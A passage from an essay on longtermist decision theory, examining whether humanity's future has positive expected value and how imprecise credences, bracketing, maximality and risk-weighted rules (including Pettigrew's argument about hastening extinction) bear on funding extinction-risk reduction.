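The expected value depends even more on how many people will live. The preprint also calculates how probable a good future must be for the expected value to reach 10^14 lives, the lowest figure that Greaves and MacAskill use. A probability of 50.00000001% is enough if 10^24 people will live, but the requirement rises to about 50.01% for 10^18 people and 100% for 10^14. One projection of falling birth rates implies only 30 billion future people, which is too few to reach 10^14 lives even if a good future were certain.

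Calling these results "robust" is misleading, though, because the case for the biosecurity programme is robust only for someone who is sure that q is above one half. At a risk of 2%, the programme gains about 4.1 billion life-years if q is 50.1% and loses about 3.9 billion if q is 49.9%. A larger M increases both the gain and the loss.

### Whether ignorance means even odds

The preprint uses the principle of indifference to get from ignorance to 50%. This principle assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. A familiar problem is that the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose an analyst with k = 1 knows only that the ratio of happiness to suffering will be between 0 and 10, and treats every value as equally likely. The future is good if the ratio is above 1, so q is 90%. Another analyst, equally ignorant, does the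 same with the ratio of suffering to happiness and gets a q of 10%.

The preprint argues that the principle is safe in this case because every possible future has an exact and equally plausible counterpart, a dystopia for each utopia. But the counterparts are equally plausible only if happiness and suffering are equally easy to produce and powerful agents are equally likely to want either. Most people who have thought about the subject reject this symmetry, though they disagree about whether the balance favors good or bad futures.

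Perfect symmetry between happiness and suffering gives an expected value of zero only if k is 1. If every future is as likely as the same future with happiness and suffering swapped, the expected H equals the expected S, and the expected value is (1 − k) × H. With k = 3 that is −2H, an enormous loss. So an analyst who gives suffering extra weight and claims to know nothing about the future ends up confident that its expected value is negative. To get zero from ignorance at every k, the analyst would have to apply the principle to the weighted totals, and it is hard to see why assumptions made in ignorance of the facts should depend on the analyst's moral views.

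The preprint also considers the objection that human lives are seldom bad on balance, perhaps because of something in our biology that would last as long as humans do. It answers that this might not hold for digital minds, that most wild and farmed animals probably have bad lives, and that natural selection can favour painful emotions. It adds that optimism may lead us to underestimate s-risks. These points are reasonable, but some of them are evidence that the future will be bad, so accepting them as evidence pushes q below 50%. If we are too ignorant to use such evidence, the points can't answer the objection. The weak version of the view is easier to defend because it lets an analyst use evidence for a good future as well as evidence for a bad one.

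### Telling 50% from 50.1%

Past cases cannot support a difference this small, because nobody has observed even one civilisation from beginning to end. Even with a coin, it takes about a million tosses to distinguish a 50.1% chance of heads from a 50% chance.

An analyst can also arrive at a probability by weighing arguments, which makes 50.1% very easy to reach. An analyst who starts at 50% and sees a 1% chance that Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument from future agents' aims should raise q to 60% ends up at 50.1%. If they also see a 1% chance that the complexity of value should lower q to 40%, they return to 50%, and a slightly higher chance puts them below it. At this level of precision, the result depends on which arguments the analyst happened to think of and whether they gave one of them 1% or 2%.

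*An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?* similarly objects that beliefs about how to improve the long-term future rest on judgement calls, meaning intuitions that the available evidence neither clearly supports nor clearly undermines. This objection seems right for a q of 50.1%. It is less damaging to someone who has considered the arguments and settled on 80%, because no single judgement call of this size would take them below 50%.

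An analyst can roughly gauge their own precision by estimating q in several ways. They might estimate the probability of a bad future instead of a good one, list the arguments in a different order, or repeat the estimate a month later. If the answers vary by five percentage points, an estimate of 52% doesn't establish the sign, and a range of probabilities describes the analyst's opinion better than any single figure.

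### Why size matters as well as probability

So far the good and the bad future have been the same size. If the good one is worth G and the bad one −B, the expected value is qG − (1 − q)B. A 90% chance of +1 and a 10% chance of −20 average 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, although the future will very probably be good. The break-even probability is

q* = B / (G + B)

which gives these results:

| Size of the bad future compared with the good one | Probability of a good future needed to break even |
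|---|---|
| One tenth | 9.1% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 10 times | 90.9% |
| 20 times | 95.2% |
| 100 times | 99% |

*Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* makes this point for the pessimist. It argues that anyone who considers how bad the future could be should take more seriously the possibility that extinction is the lesser evil. An optimist can use the same table if the good futures are larger than the bad ones, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz think.

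A very large future can also affect the expected value more than a smaller but much more probable one. Suppose there is a 99% chance that humanity stays on Earth and has 10^16 descendants, with a 90% chance that their lives are good. In the remaining 1% of cases, humanity settles space and has 10^24 descendants, with a 49% chance that their lives are good. If each good life counts as +1 and each bad life as −1, the Earth-bound futures contribute about +8 × 10^15 to the expected value, and the space futures contribute 0.01 × (0.49 − 0.51) × 10^24 = −2 × 10^20. The total is negative even though the overall probability of a good future is about 90%.

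The formula (2q − 1)M can still give the right answer if the analyst redefines its terms. M becomes the average size of the future, whether good or bad, and q becomes the share of that average that comes from good futures. In the example with −20, the good future contributes 0.9 and the bad one 2, so M is 2.9 and q is 0.9/2.9, or 31%. The result is (0.62 − 1) × 2.9 = −1.1, as before. An analyst who asks experts how likely a good future is should therefore also ask how large the good and bad futures would be, because that probability alone can't be used as q.

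A credence that the *expected value* is positive is also different from the probability that the future will turn out well. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* reports such a credence from each contributor. Someone might be 95% confident that the future will turn out well but only 60% confident that preventing extinction has positive expected value, if they suspect that the remaining 5% includes something terrible. Using the 60% as q in the formula would be a mistake.

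Most futures may also lie between very good and very bad. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against making existential risk the sole priority, though it accepts that this would be justified if likely futures fell into two groups of sharply different value. A two-outcome model is a tolerable simplification for judging only whether the future's expected value is positive or negative. *Axiological Cluelessness* tries 100 possible futures, ranging from one in which every life is good to one in which every life is bad, first with equal probabilities and then with a bell curve that favours the middle. The required probabilities are the same to the nearest order of magnitude.

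### When there may be no expected value

All these calculations assume that the future has an expected value. Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that it may not, even if no possible future has infinite value.

He illustrates the problem with the Pasadena game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The result is worth 2 if that happens on the first toss, −2 on the second, 8/3 on the third, and so on, with the amounts growing and the signs alternating. Multiplying each result by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on. In this order, the sum approaches 0.69. But the order is arbitrary, and adding 16 losses after every gain makes the sum approach −0.69 without leaving anything out. The game has no expected value, because there is no reason to prefer either total.

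Wilkinson's model of the far future leads to the same problem. He supposes that life spreads to clusters, such as groups of galaxies, which the expansion of the universe eventually carries too far apart for any disaster to travel between them. Each cluster is at least as likely to found another as to die out. The more clusters there are, the less likely it is that all of them will die out. The total value is the number of years that all the clusters last, multiplied by the average value of such a year, which may be positive or negative.

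In a simplified version that he calls the Aquila game, the probability of very large totals falls slowly. A total 100 times as large is only about 10 times less likely, so each 100-fold step up in size adds ten times as much to the expected value as the step before. The good futures then add up to plus infinity and the bad ones to minus infinity, so the overall expected value is undefined. A higher q doesn't help, because both sums are still infinite even if good futures are 99 times as likely as bad ones. Giving the model a low probability doesn't help either, because an infinite sum multiplied by one in a million is still infinite.

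With fixed rates, the model produces exactly these probabilities only if clusters start new ones exactly as often as they die. If they die more often, the average total is finite. If they start new ones more often, some futures go on forever, which brings in the infinite values that Wilkinson set aside. But nobody knows the rates, and if an analyst spreads their credence evenly over rates just below the balance point, the average total is infinite again.

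Wilkinson's own reply is Invariant Value Theory. It values a future by ranking the possible outcomes from worst to best, cutting off the same small amount of probability at each end, and calculating the expected value of what remains. The future's value is the limit of this result as the cuts shrink towards zero. If the good and bad outcomes mirror each other, they cancel at every step and the value is zero. An extended version compares two actions by taking the difference between their outcomes at each point in the ranking before adding up. It implies that reducing extinction risk is good if the distribution leans towards good futures, bad if it leans towards bad ones, and neutral if it is symmetrical.

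One drawback of the theory is that it violates Independence, the principle that if A is better than B, then A mixed with some chance of a third option is better than B mixed with the same chance of that option. Cutting equal amounts from both ends may also seem arbitrary, though Wilkinson points out that no other way of cutting always gives a symmetrical gamble the value at its centre. He mentions the alternative of letting extreme outcomes count for less and less as they grow, but that means giving up neutrality about risk.

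The theory also makes q = 0.5 an even sharper boundary, which is more worrying for a valuation of extinction risk. If the distribution leans at all towards good futures, any reduction in extinction risk is worth more than any finite benefit to people now alive. If it leans at all towards bad futures, the same reduction does more harm than any finite benefit could make up for. The difference between 49.9% and 50.1%, which was worth about 8 billion life-years in the biosecurity example, is worth more than any finite number of life-years under this theory.

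## Using a range of probabilities instead of one

An analyst whose estimates of the probability of a good future vary between 45% and 60% can use an imprecise credence, a degree of belief represented by a set of probabilities, with none singled out as the right one.

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, discusses an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in some unknown proportion. The probability of drawing a red ball is exactly one third, while the probability of drawing a black one could be anything from zero to two thirds. The probabilities of black and yellow must always add up to exactly two thirds, so the set consists of complete probability functions, each covering every colour, rather than separate numbers.

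Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability function fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the opposite.

### From −0.1M to +0.2M

Suppose, as in the last section, that everything after the present generation will be worth either +M or −M. An analyst thinks the probability q of the good outcome lies somewhere from 0.45 to 0.60. Each value of q gives its own expected value, (2q − 1)M:

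| q | Expected value of survival | With a bonus of 0.01M for survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | −0.1M | −0.09M |
| 0.50 | 0 | +0.01M |
| 0.55 | +0.1M | +0.11M |
| 0.60 | +0.2M | +0.21M |

A programme that cuts the probability of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth between −0.001M and +0.002M. At the midpoint of the range, q is 0.525 and survival is worth +0.05M. The midpoint is the right summary only if the analyst gives equal weight to both halves of the range, and they chose a range because they had no basis for any particular weights.

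The last column shows how this differs from a credence of exactly 50%. An analyst with q at 0.50 values survival at zero, so any bonus for survival makes it the better option. With the range, a bonus of 0.01M changes every figure, but some are still negative, so the question remains open. Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening. Analysts can use it to test their own beliefs, because if a trivial gain on one side would decide the question for them, they thought the two sides were equal.

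The lives of people now alive are such a gain. If M is 10^16, their 4 × 10^11 life-years are only 0.00004M, which was enough to make the expected value positive at exactly even odds. With this range, they would have to exceed 0.1M to make it positive at every probability, which would require M to be below 4 × 10^12. New evidence can also be too slight to matter. An argument that adds one percentage point to every probability in the set moves the range to 0.46–0.61, and the expected value could still be positive or negative.

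### When unknown effects cancel and when they don't

Whether ignorance justifies 50% or a range depends on the kind of ignorance. *Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) distinguishes two kinds. Greaves calls the first simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless. For example, helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. This changes which children they conceive, and so everything those children and their descendants do. The actual effects are unlikely to cancel. If 10,000 effects are each worth +1 or −1 at random, their total will be about 80 away from zero on average, and this distance tends to grow as effects accumulate. But the effects do cancel in expectation, because for every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does.

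Complex cluelessness arises when there are reasons to think that the unforeseen effects of one option would be systematically better, there are reasons to think the same of the other option, and it is unclear how to weigh the two sets of reasons. Greaves's example is giving away bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children affects the size of the population, and the arguments that the world has too many people are not symmetrical with the arguments that it has too few. She sees no plausible principle that requires a credence of 50% whenever the arguments on a question are inconclusive.

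We can find out which kind of ignorance we have about the sign of the future by reversing each argument and checking whether the reverse is equally plausible. The main argument for a good future was that powerful agents will deliberately create happy beings. It is much less plausible that they will deliberately create miserable ones, so the two don't cancel. The main argument for a bad future was that beings without power may suffer as a by-product of useful work. It isn't obviously as likely that such work happens to make them happy. That leaves a claim about motives and a claim about neglect, and nobody has a scale for comparing them. The result also depends on k and on how much a small animal's welfare counts. This fits Greaves's description of complex cluelessness very closely, although *Axiological Cluelessness* treats the sign as a case of simple cluelessness when it pairs each utopia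 with an equally plausible dystopia.

Some of our ignorance about the future is still simple. For example, a safety programme will change which individuals are born, and an analyst can ignore that. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. If so, analysts need another reason to ignore even the simple cases, but the argument doesn't support a credence of 50% in the complex ones.

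### The case for a range

Mogensen argues that when the evidence is incomplete and points in several directions, a rational person's beliefs should be similarly indefinite. He calls the alternative, that we can always assign probabilities and choose the option with the highest expected value, the "Naïve Response". He compares the Against Malaria Foundation with a charity that grants wishes to sick children at about $7,500 per wish. Some studies find that when fewer children die, births fall by enough to offset the extra survivors, while others find a smaller fall. Either outcome could affect technology, the environment and, very slightly, the risk of extinction. Since a change of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point in that risk could outweigh every direct benefit, he doubts that a single probability can represent what we know.

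Mogensen extends the doubt to work aimed at the far future, including AI safety, because there is no good evidence that it achieves its ultimate aims. In the notation used here, that doubt is mostly about D. The case for a range is at least as strong for the bracket, since we may eventually learn whether a safety technique works, but we won't be able to observe the next million years. Mogensen admits that he can't prove that anyone's range must be wide enough to leave these choices open. He relies on an intuition he considers forceful and widely shared, and he is still inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities.

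Anthony DiGiovanni has developed the argument further in a series of forum essays, *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*. A background essay on whether you should go with your best guess argues against "precise Bayesianism", the view that a rational person has one exact probability for everything. *A note against the maximality rule*, which criticises his conclusions, illustrates the proposal with a credence of 0.45 to 0.65 that a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk. The analyst doesn't have to say how likely each number in that range is to be right. Doing so would bring back a single probability, the weighted average.

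His main addition is unawareness. In DiGiovanni (2025), *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, he says that we can't conceive of many of the futures that matter, and that our intuitive comparisons can't account for them precisely enough. For example, suppose an analyst gives 60% to futures they can describe, worth +0.2M on average, and 40% to everything they haven't thought of, worth anywhere from −0.5M to +0.5M on average. The total runs from −0.08M to +0.32M, so it could be positive or negative, even though the futures they can describe are positive on average.

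In a summary of his argument, also called *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni explains why an optimist shouldn't count the unknown part as zero just because we don't know whether it is good or bad. He says that this ignorance doesn't make good and bad exactly symmetrical, because discovering a new possibility should change what we expect of those still undiscovered. For example, an analyst who learns of one unexpected source of suffering has some reason to expect more. This is a good argument against an exact zero, but it doesn't settle how wide the range for the unknown part should be, and most of the result depends on that width.

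Jim Buhler questions the judgement calls themselves. *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls* (Buhler, 2025) considers the view that we should help humanity reach its potential by reducing existential risk and steering towards bigger futures. Buhler says that whether this view escapes cluelessness depends on whether we should trust all the decisive judgement calls behind it. Buhler's *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?* gives a reason not to trust them. Being wrong about what benefits the far future never made anyone less likely to survive or reproduce, so we have no reason to expect our intuitions about it to be accurate. Natural selection may well have favoured optimism, because people who expect things to go well are more willing to have children.

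This weakens bare hunches more than explicit arguments. A person can reason about motives and incentives using abilities that evolution did select for, then apply the conclusions to distant descendants. But the final weighing of those conclusions is still a hunch, and a q of 52% depends on it. Pessimists' hunches should be treated with the same suspicion, because their ancestors gained from being alert to danger.

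In a forum comment, Charbel Raphael objects to the long list of questions that critics of this kind want answered. He says the case for reducing extinction risk needs only a specific variable, the probability of extinction, and interventions that plausibly lower it. That is a reasonable way to run a safety programme, but it assumes that lowering the probability of extinction is good, which is the point in dispute here.

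### The case for one number

Defenders of precise credences say that a best guess is always available and that refusing to state it discards information. A participant in *Maximality seems asymmetrical and losing information?* considers a forecaster who reports a probability of 10% to 40%. The participant argues that the forecaster should have combined the analysis into one figure, say 30%, or explained when each end applies. A reader given neither will probably weight the ends equally and use 25%, so the forecaster has left the work to someone less informed.

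Greaves calls a similar position the "sceptical response". On this view, rational people settle on some probabilities by whatever means, the expected values follow, and cluelessness is special only in that people may settle on different numbers. She thinks this may be correct. She also points out that ordinary decisions meet her three conditions. When people choose a career, decide whether to have children or vote for a war, they face strong arguments on both sides and have no agreed way to weigh them, but few feel paralysed.

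Another argument, which Mogensen takes from the philosopher Adam Elga, concerns coherence. Someone whose probability for an event ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 knows that they will be offered two bets in quick succession. Bet A wins $15 if the event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does. Bet B wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't, so accepting both bets wins $5 for certain. Bet A has an expected value of −$2.50 at a probability of 0.7, and so does bet B at 0.3. A permissive rule therefore allows the person to refuse each bet in turn and miss the sure gain. A person with a single probability can't refuse both, because the two expected values always add up to $5, so at least one must be positive.

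One commenter on DiGiovanni's summary cites Elga's article as a reason to reject the whole argument from unawareness. Mogensen answers that we can call refusing both bets irrational if we give up the principle that a series of individually rational choices is always rational. That seems a small sacrifice, since someone who considers both bets together will see that taking both is better on every probability in the set. The example is also a poor guide to extinction, because nobody offers a second bet there that makes up for the first.

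The best-developed alternative is Gregory Lewis's essay *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*. It accepts that Greaves and Mogensen have found a real problem, but keeps precise credences and adds a measure of how easily they change. A credence of 50% that a well-tested coin will land heads is resilient, because further tosses will hardly change it. A credence of 52% that the future will be good may be fragile, so that an hour's thought could change it to 47% or 60%. Lewis says his own belief that economic growth in poor countries is good for the far future is fragile in this way. He expects that spending a week or a decade on the question would change his central estimate but reduce his remaining uncertainty only a little.

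When an estimate is fragile, an analyst has reason to investigate further. Suppose the best guess for q is 0.525, so that survival is worth +0.05M, and a year's study would move q to either 0.45 or 0.60, with equal probability. If the analyst studies first and supports survival only when the answer is 0.60, they get 0.2M half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 0.1M. That is twice the value of deciding now, provided that the decision can wait and that study would move q that far. Lewis accepts that it might not. If such questions proved intractable, he would be roughly indifferent, as he is in simple cases.

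Lewis also has several objections to ranges. He might think the probability of rain tomorrow could be 5% or 70%, but he has some impression of which is more reasonable, and a bare set leaves that impression out. One outlier in the set can then block a comparison on which all the others agree. A range can also fail to narrow as evidence comes in. Suppose someone starts with every possible probability that a coin lands heads, and sees 80 heads in 100 tosses. One member of the set matches what someone would believe after already seeing a million tails, and it still puts the probability of heads below 0.01% after the 100 tosses. Others are equally resistant to evidence in the opposite direction, so the range stays as wide as it was. The evidence on whether the future is good or bad will be much weaker than 100 tosses, so a few mildly resistant members could keep the question open forever.

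Lewis's most interesting evidence that quick, precise guesses on unfamiliar subjects carry information comes from forecasting. In December 2017 he gave a 10% probability that another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019, though he knew almost nothing about the politics of the 27 countries. None did. Somebody with a range of 5% to 60% couldn't have said that an even bet against a referendum was better than no bet. Across his forecasts, Lewis reports an average error score of about 0.23, compared with about 0.32 for the median forecaster on the same questions. Perfect forecasts would score 0, and always answering 50% would score 0.5.

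Lewis thinks judgements about the far future differ from these only in degree, but the difference is very large. Tetlock found that forecasters' accuracy fades within a few years, even though they can check their answers and improve. Their record supports using single numbers for D, where some of the intermediate steps will resolve within a few years, but it provides very little evidence about q.

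### Whether the ends are as arbitrary as a point

If 52% is too exact, the endpoints 45% and 60% may be too. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* argues that plausibility fades gradually, without a cutoff. The most extreme probabilities in a set are then the most arbitrary to include, and they also determine whether the set gives both positive and negative results. In the worked example, raising the lower end from 0.45 to 0.51 would make every result positive. Mogensen mentions a possible fix, which is to let probabilities belong to the set to different degrees. Lewis points out that someone could use those degrees as weights to calculate an average, which would again give a single number.

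Theorists don't yet have a rule for how wide the range should be. The philosopher Roger White proposed that it should include every objective chance the evidence leaves open. James Joyce answered with the example of a coin drawn at random from an urn, where every coin biased towards one side is matched by another equally biased towards the other. The drawn coin's chance of landing on a given side could be anything, but the right credence is exactly one half. This is another case of simple cluelessness, and it shows that not knowing the chances doesn't by itself justify a wide range.

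The objection is fair, but single numbers are no better near the point where the sign changes. Lewis says that precise estimates are less sensitive to arbitrary choices than sets are, which is true when q is 80% but not, as the last section showed, when it is 50.1%. Even if the ends of a range are a little arbitrary, readers can at least see from it that the answer is unsettled, which they can't see from a single number.

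### Setting the range

Starting with complete forecasts is better than starting with two end points. An analyst can write down a few views that well-informed people hold, such as one based on the aims of future agents and one based on our treatment of animals, and work out what each implies for q and for the size of the good and bad futures. This records the conditions behind each end of the range, as the critic of the 10% to 40% forecast wanted. A view belongs in the set if someone who knew the evidence could defend it. Logical possibility isn't enough, because then every range would run from 0 to 1.

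Keeping each forecaster's probabilities together also prevents the range from becoming wider than their views support. Suppose an optimist gives humanity a 50% chance of settling space and a 70% chance that a settled future is good, because only cooperative civilisations get that far. A pessimist gives 10% and 30%. If good settled futures count as +M, bad ones as −M and all other futures as zero, survival is worth 0.5 × 0.4M = +0.2M to the optimist and 0.1 × (−0.4M) = −0.04M to the pessimist. An analyst who turns these views into two separate ranges will also combine 50% with 30%, a pair neither forecaster holds, and get −0.2M. Calculations with more steps create more such combinations.

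The range should be at least as wide as the variation between an analyst's own repeated guesses, which the last section suggested measuring. That variation is only a minimum because it leaves out considerations that the analyst ignores every time. After setting the range, the analyst should move each end by a few points and report whether the sign changes. They should also give their best guess alongside the range, as in "About 52%, and anything from 45% to 60% seems defensible." Readers who want a single number then have one, and those who object to a single number can see which others are defensible.

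The most common mistake is to treat "unknown" as 50%. Someone who says "I don't know whether the future will be good" has no grounds for choosing a probability, whereas a credence of 50% is a definite opinion that makes any bet at slightly better than even odds worth taking. An analyst who substitutes 50% will report a firm conclusion when the possible good and bad futures have only cancelled out, leaving the interests of people now alive to break the tie.

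Another mistake is to choose a range for the result it gives. An optimist can set the range at 0.51 to 0.90 and conclude that survival is good on every reasonable view. A sceptic can add one forecast of 0.49 and conclude that nobody can tell. Both ranges look modest. The analyst should choose the range before calculating any expected values and give reasons for its highest and lowest probabilities, or ask a colleague who doesn't know the break-even point to choose them. If the lower end is just above one half, readers should ask why the analyst excluded the next lower forecast.

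## Choosing a decision rule when the sign is in doubt

A donor whose range of probabilities is consistent with the long-term future having positive or negative expected value still has to do something with the money, so they need a rule for choosing.

Suppose, as before, that everything after the present generation will be worth either +M or −M. The probability q of the good outcome lies between 0.45 and 0.60, with a best guess of 0.52. M is 100,000 units, and nothing of value would replace humanity. The donor can fund a safety programme that cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point, or a health charity that does more for people now alive and has no lasting effects. The figures are invented, and they show the difference from doing nothing:

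| Option | Effect on people now alive | Total if q = 0.45 | Total if q = 0.52 | Total if q = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety programme | 5 | −95 | 45 | 205 |
| Health charity | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raising the risk by one point | −5 | 95 | −45 | −205 |

The last row belongs in the comparison because some rules permit it or even favour it.

### Expected value and maximality

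Maximising expected value at the best guess selects the safety programme, at 45 units. If q is below 50.75%, the charity does better than the safety programme, and below 48.75%, the best option is the last row, which makes extinction more likely. These thresholds are only two percentage points apart, and nobody can estimate q that precisely.

Maximality rejects an option only if some other option is at least as good on every probability in the range and better on at least one. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) consider it the appropriate rule for someone who judges acts by their consequences and has imprecise credences. They argue that a stricter rule would forbid options that are no worse than the alternatives.

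In the table, maximality rejects only doing nothing, because giving to the charity is 20 units better for every value of q. It permits averting extinction, but also giving to the charity instead or raising the risk. Mogensen uses the rule to argue that many of the priorities effective altruists have proposed are hard to defend. The rule is nearly useless as advice to a donor, and it rules out less as the range of q widens.

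As in Elga's example of the two bets, a series of permissible choices can also waste money. A donor could fund the safety programme on Monday and the option in the last row on Tuesday. The two would cancel out, and the donor would miss the 40 units that funding the charity on both days would have gained. Judging whole plans instead of single choices, as Kollin and colleagues recommend, prevents this waste but doesn't tell the donor what to do on Monday.

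### The best worst case

A cautious donor might compare the lowest expected value of each option and choose the option with the highest one. In the table that is the charity, with a guaranteed 20 units. The safety programme loses because its lowest value is −95, and it would still lose if the top of the range were 0.99 instead of 0.60. Under this rule only the most pessimistic forecast matters, so a single outlier can decide the result.

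The rule has a worse defect, which the table hides because it lists differences from doing nothing. Suppose the donor applies the rule to the total value of the world instead, and the risk of extinction is currently 5%. All four options do worst at a q of 0.45, where survival is worth −10,000:

- AI safety programme: 0.96 × (−10,000) + 5 = −9,595
- Doing nothing: 0.95 × (−10,000) = −9,500
- Health charity: −9,500 + 20 = −9,480
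- Raising the risk: 0.94 × (−10,000) − 5 = −9,405

The last option now has the best worst case. With the same forecasts, the same rule recommends against any gamble with human survival when applied to what the donor changes, but recommends making extinction more likely when applied to how the world turns out. Expected value and maximality avoid this problem because they compare the options at one probability at a time.

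Worst-case reasoning can also lead people to disregard evidence. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) considers an agent who picks the policy with the smallest worst-case expected loss. In the case it examines, she knows how probable the outcomes are but not how they relate to what she observes. It is then optimal for her to ignore the observation and choose the best action for the known probabilities. This is sensible for a single observation she can't interpret. But much of the evidence about the far future is hard to interpret in the same way, and an analyst who ignored all of it would be left with their initial opinion.

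### Bracketing

Kollin and colleagues propose bracketing, which means setting aside the effects one is clueless about and deciding on the rest. They illustrate it with Mogensen's choice between a malaria charity and one that grants wishes to sick children. The malaria charity is worth 10 to a child it saves, and the other is worth 1 to a child whose wish it grants. Future generations get −100 if resources run out and +50 if they don't. The probability of running out is 30% if the money goes to wishes, but anywhere from 30% to 80% if it saves lives, because of population growth. The expected value is therefore 6 for granting wishes and between −60 and 15 for preventing malaria. Maximality permits both. Someone using bracketing would leave out future generations, compare 10 with 1 and choose the malaria charity.

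Applied to the table above, bracketing leaves out later generations and selects the health charity, by 20 units to 5. If the safety programme did 25 units of good for people now alive, bracketing would select the programme instead. Jones's restriction to existing people is similar, but bracketing leaves out later generations because of ignorance rather than a moral view, and its result can change as we learn more. If the range of probabilities narrowed to 0.51–0.60, the programme would be worth at least 25 units at every probability in the range, so later generations would count again and bracketing would select the programme.

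There are two versions of the theory. The "bottom-up" version considers each beneficiary separately and sets aside those for whom it is unclear which option is better. This can lead it to choose a clearly worse option. Suppose option A gives Ann 1 for certain and also gives 10 to either Bob or Cara, depending on some event whose probability is completely unknown. Option B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of Bob and Cara would have missed out under A. B is better by 20 to 11 whatever happens. But it is unclear which option is better for Bob or for Cara, so the bottom-up version considers only Ann and selects A. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a "top-down" version, which looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom, taken together, it is clear which option is better. In this example, the largest such group is all three people, so the top-down version selects B.

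Both versions can go round in circles. In the following case each cell gives the benefit to one person and then to another, and the probability of the event is again unknown:

| Option | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2 | 2, 10 |
| B | 1, 20 | 1, 2 |
| C | 0, 10 | 0, 20 |

A beats B because it is better for the first person, and it is unclear which is better for the second. B beats C in the same way. But C beats A because it is clearly better for the two people together, by 10 to 4 or 20 to 12. Kollin and colleagues reply that bracketing concerns which option to choose, not which is better, and that all three are permissible when a donor faces them together. They also show that a donor who plans ahead won't pay for a series of swaps that leaves everyone worse off.

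Dividing up the beneficiaries is awkward in the case of extinction, because survival determines whether most of them exist. Kollin and colleagues suggest using regions of space and time in place of people. What gets set aside can then depend on how finely an analyst divides those regions. Suppose survival is clearly bad, by 8 units, for the animals that people will farm over the next few decades, and everything later is unclear. An analyst who treats those animals as a separate group has to count them, and the safety programme's 5 units become −3. Bracketing therefore doesn't always remove the doubt about sign. The moral objection to ignoring future people also applies to bracketing, because the effects an analyst sets aside will still happen.

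Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favours helping people in the near term over trying to influence the far future. Longtermists sometimes answer that extinction is a special case, since its effects last forever and are easy to predict. The reply is that we don't know whether our actions make extinction more or less likely. Cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, and research meant to prevent pandemics might help someone build a weapon. This doubt about D could also undermine the near-term case for AI safety. If nobody can tell whether a programme raises or lowers the risk, bracketing sets aside its effect on people alive today as well as on future generations.

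### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

Even someone with exact probabilities may want to avoid risk. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives the example of a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. She is certain to see 49 new species at one nature reserve, and has an equal chance of seeing 100 or none at the other. The second reserve has the higher expected value, but it seems reasonable to choose the first.

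The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that allows for this, risk-weighted expected utility. With two possible outcomes, the value of a gamble is

worse outcome + R(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

where p is the probability of the better outcome. R is a function that expresses a person's attitude to risk. If R(p) = p, the result is the ordinary expected value. If R(p) = p^1.5, a 50% chance counts as only 35%, so the gamble on 100 species is worth about 35 and the birdwatcher takes the certain 49.

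The same function can change the value of the future from positive to negative. Suppose survival has a 60% chance of being worth +100 and a 40% chance of being worth −100, while extinction is worth zero. The expected value of survival is +20, but 0.6^1.5 is about 0.465, so its risk-weighted value is −100 + 0.465 × 200 = −7. For someone with this attitude, survival is better than extinction only if the probability of a good future exceeds 63%, compared with 50% under expected value.

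Pettigrew's own model has four outcomes and is much more favourable to the optimist. In the best of them, 10 billion people at a time live extraordinarily happy lives for a billion years, which comes to 10^19 life-years. The worst is equally long and equally intense misery. The last column gives the weight of each outcome when R(p) = p^1.5:

| Outcome | Value | Probability | Risk-adjusted weight |
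|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy future | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.000000032 |
| Long mediocre or shorter happy future | 10^11 | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | About 1.5% |
| Long miserable future | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00000015 |

Pettigrew compares a charity that lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000 with an imaginary one that raises it by the same amount, peacefully and painlessly. Lowering it adds about a billion happy life-years to the expected value. But the risk-weighted calculation gives misery almost five times the weight of the long happy future, even though misery is a hundred times less probable. This reverses the order, so that raising the probability of extinction is best, doing nothing comes next and lowering it is worst. On these figures, the order reverses once the exponent passes about 1.41. That is not an extreme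 attitude to risk, since it describes a birdwatcher who would swap an even chance of seeing 100 species for a certainty of seeing 38.

Changing the 1% risk of extinction doesn't affect the order. Adding value for art and knowledge, which only the happy future would contain, helps the optimist's case. At an exponent of 1.5, the order changes back if they make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable, but at 1.6 even a factor of eight isn't enough. The order can also change back if the donations improve the odds of a happy future given survival. A modest improvement is enough at 1.5, but it would have to be dramatic at 2.

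Pettigrew also argues that donors who don't mind risk may be in the same position, because they are choosing for other people. He imagines the leader of eight roped climbers who must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Five would go on and three would turn back. He thinks she should turn back, because someone making a choice that could seriously harm others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Since most people dislike risk, the right rule for choosing on humanity's behalf might be cautious enough to favour extinction.

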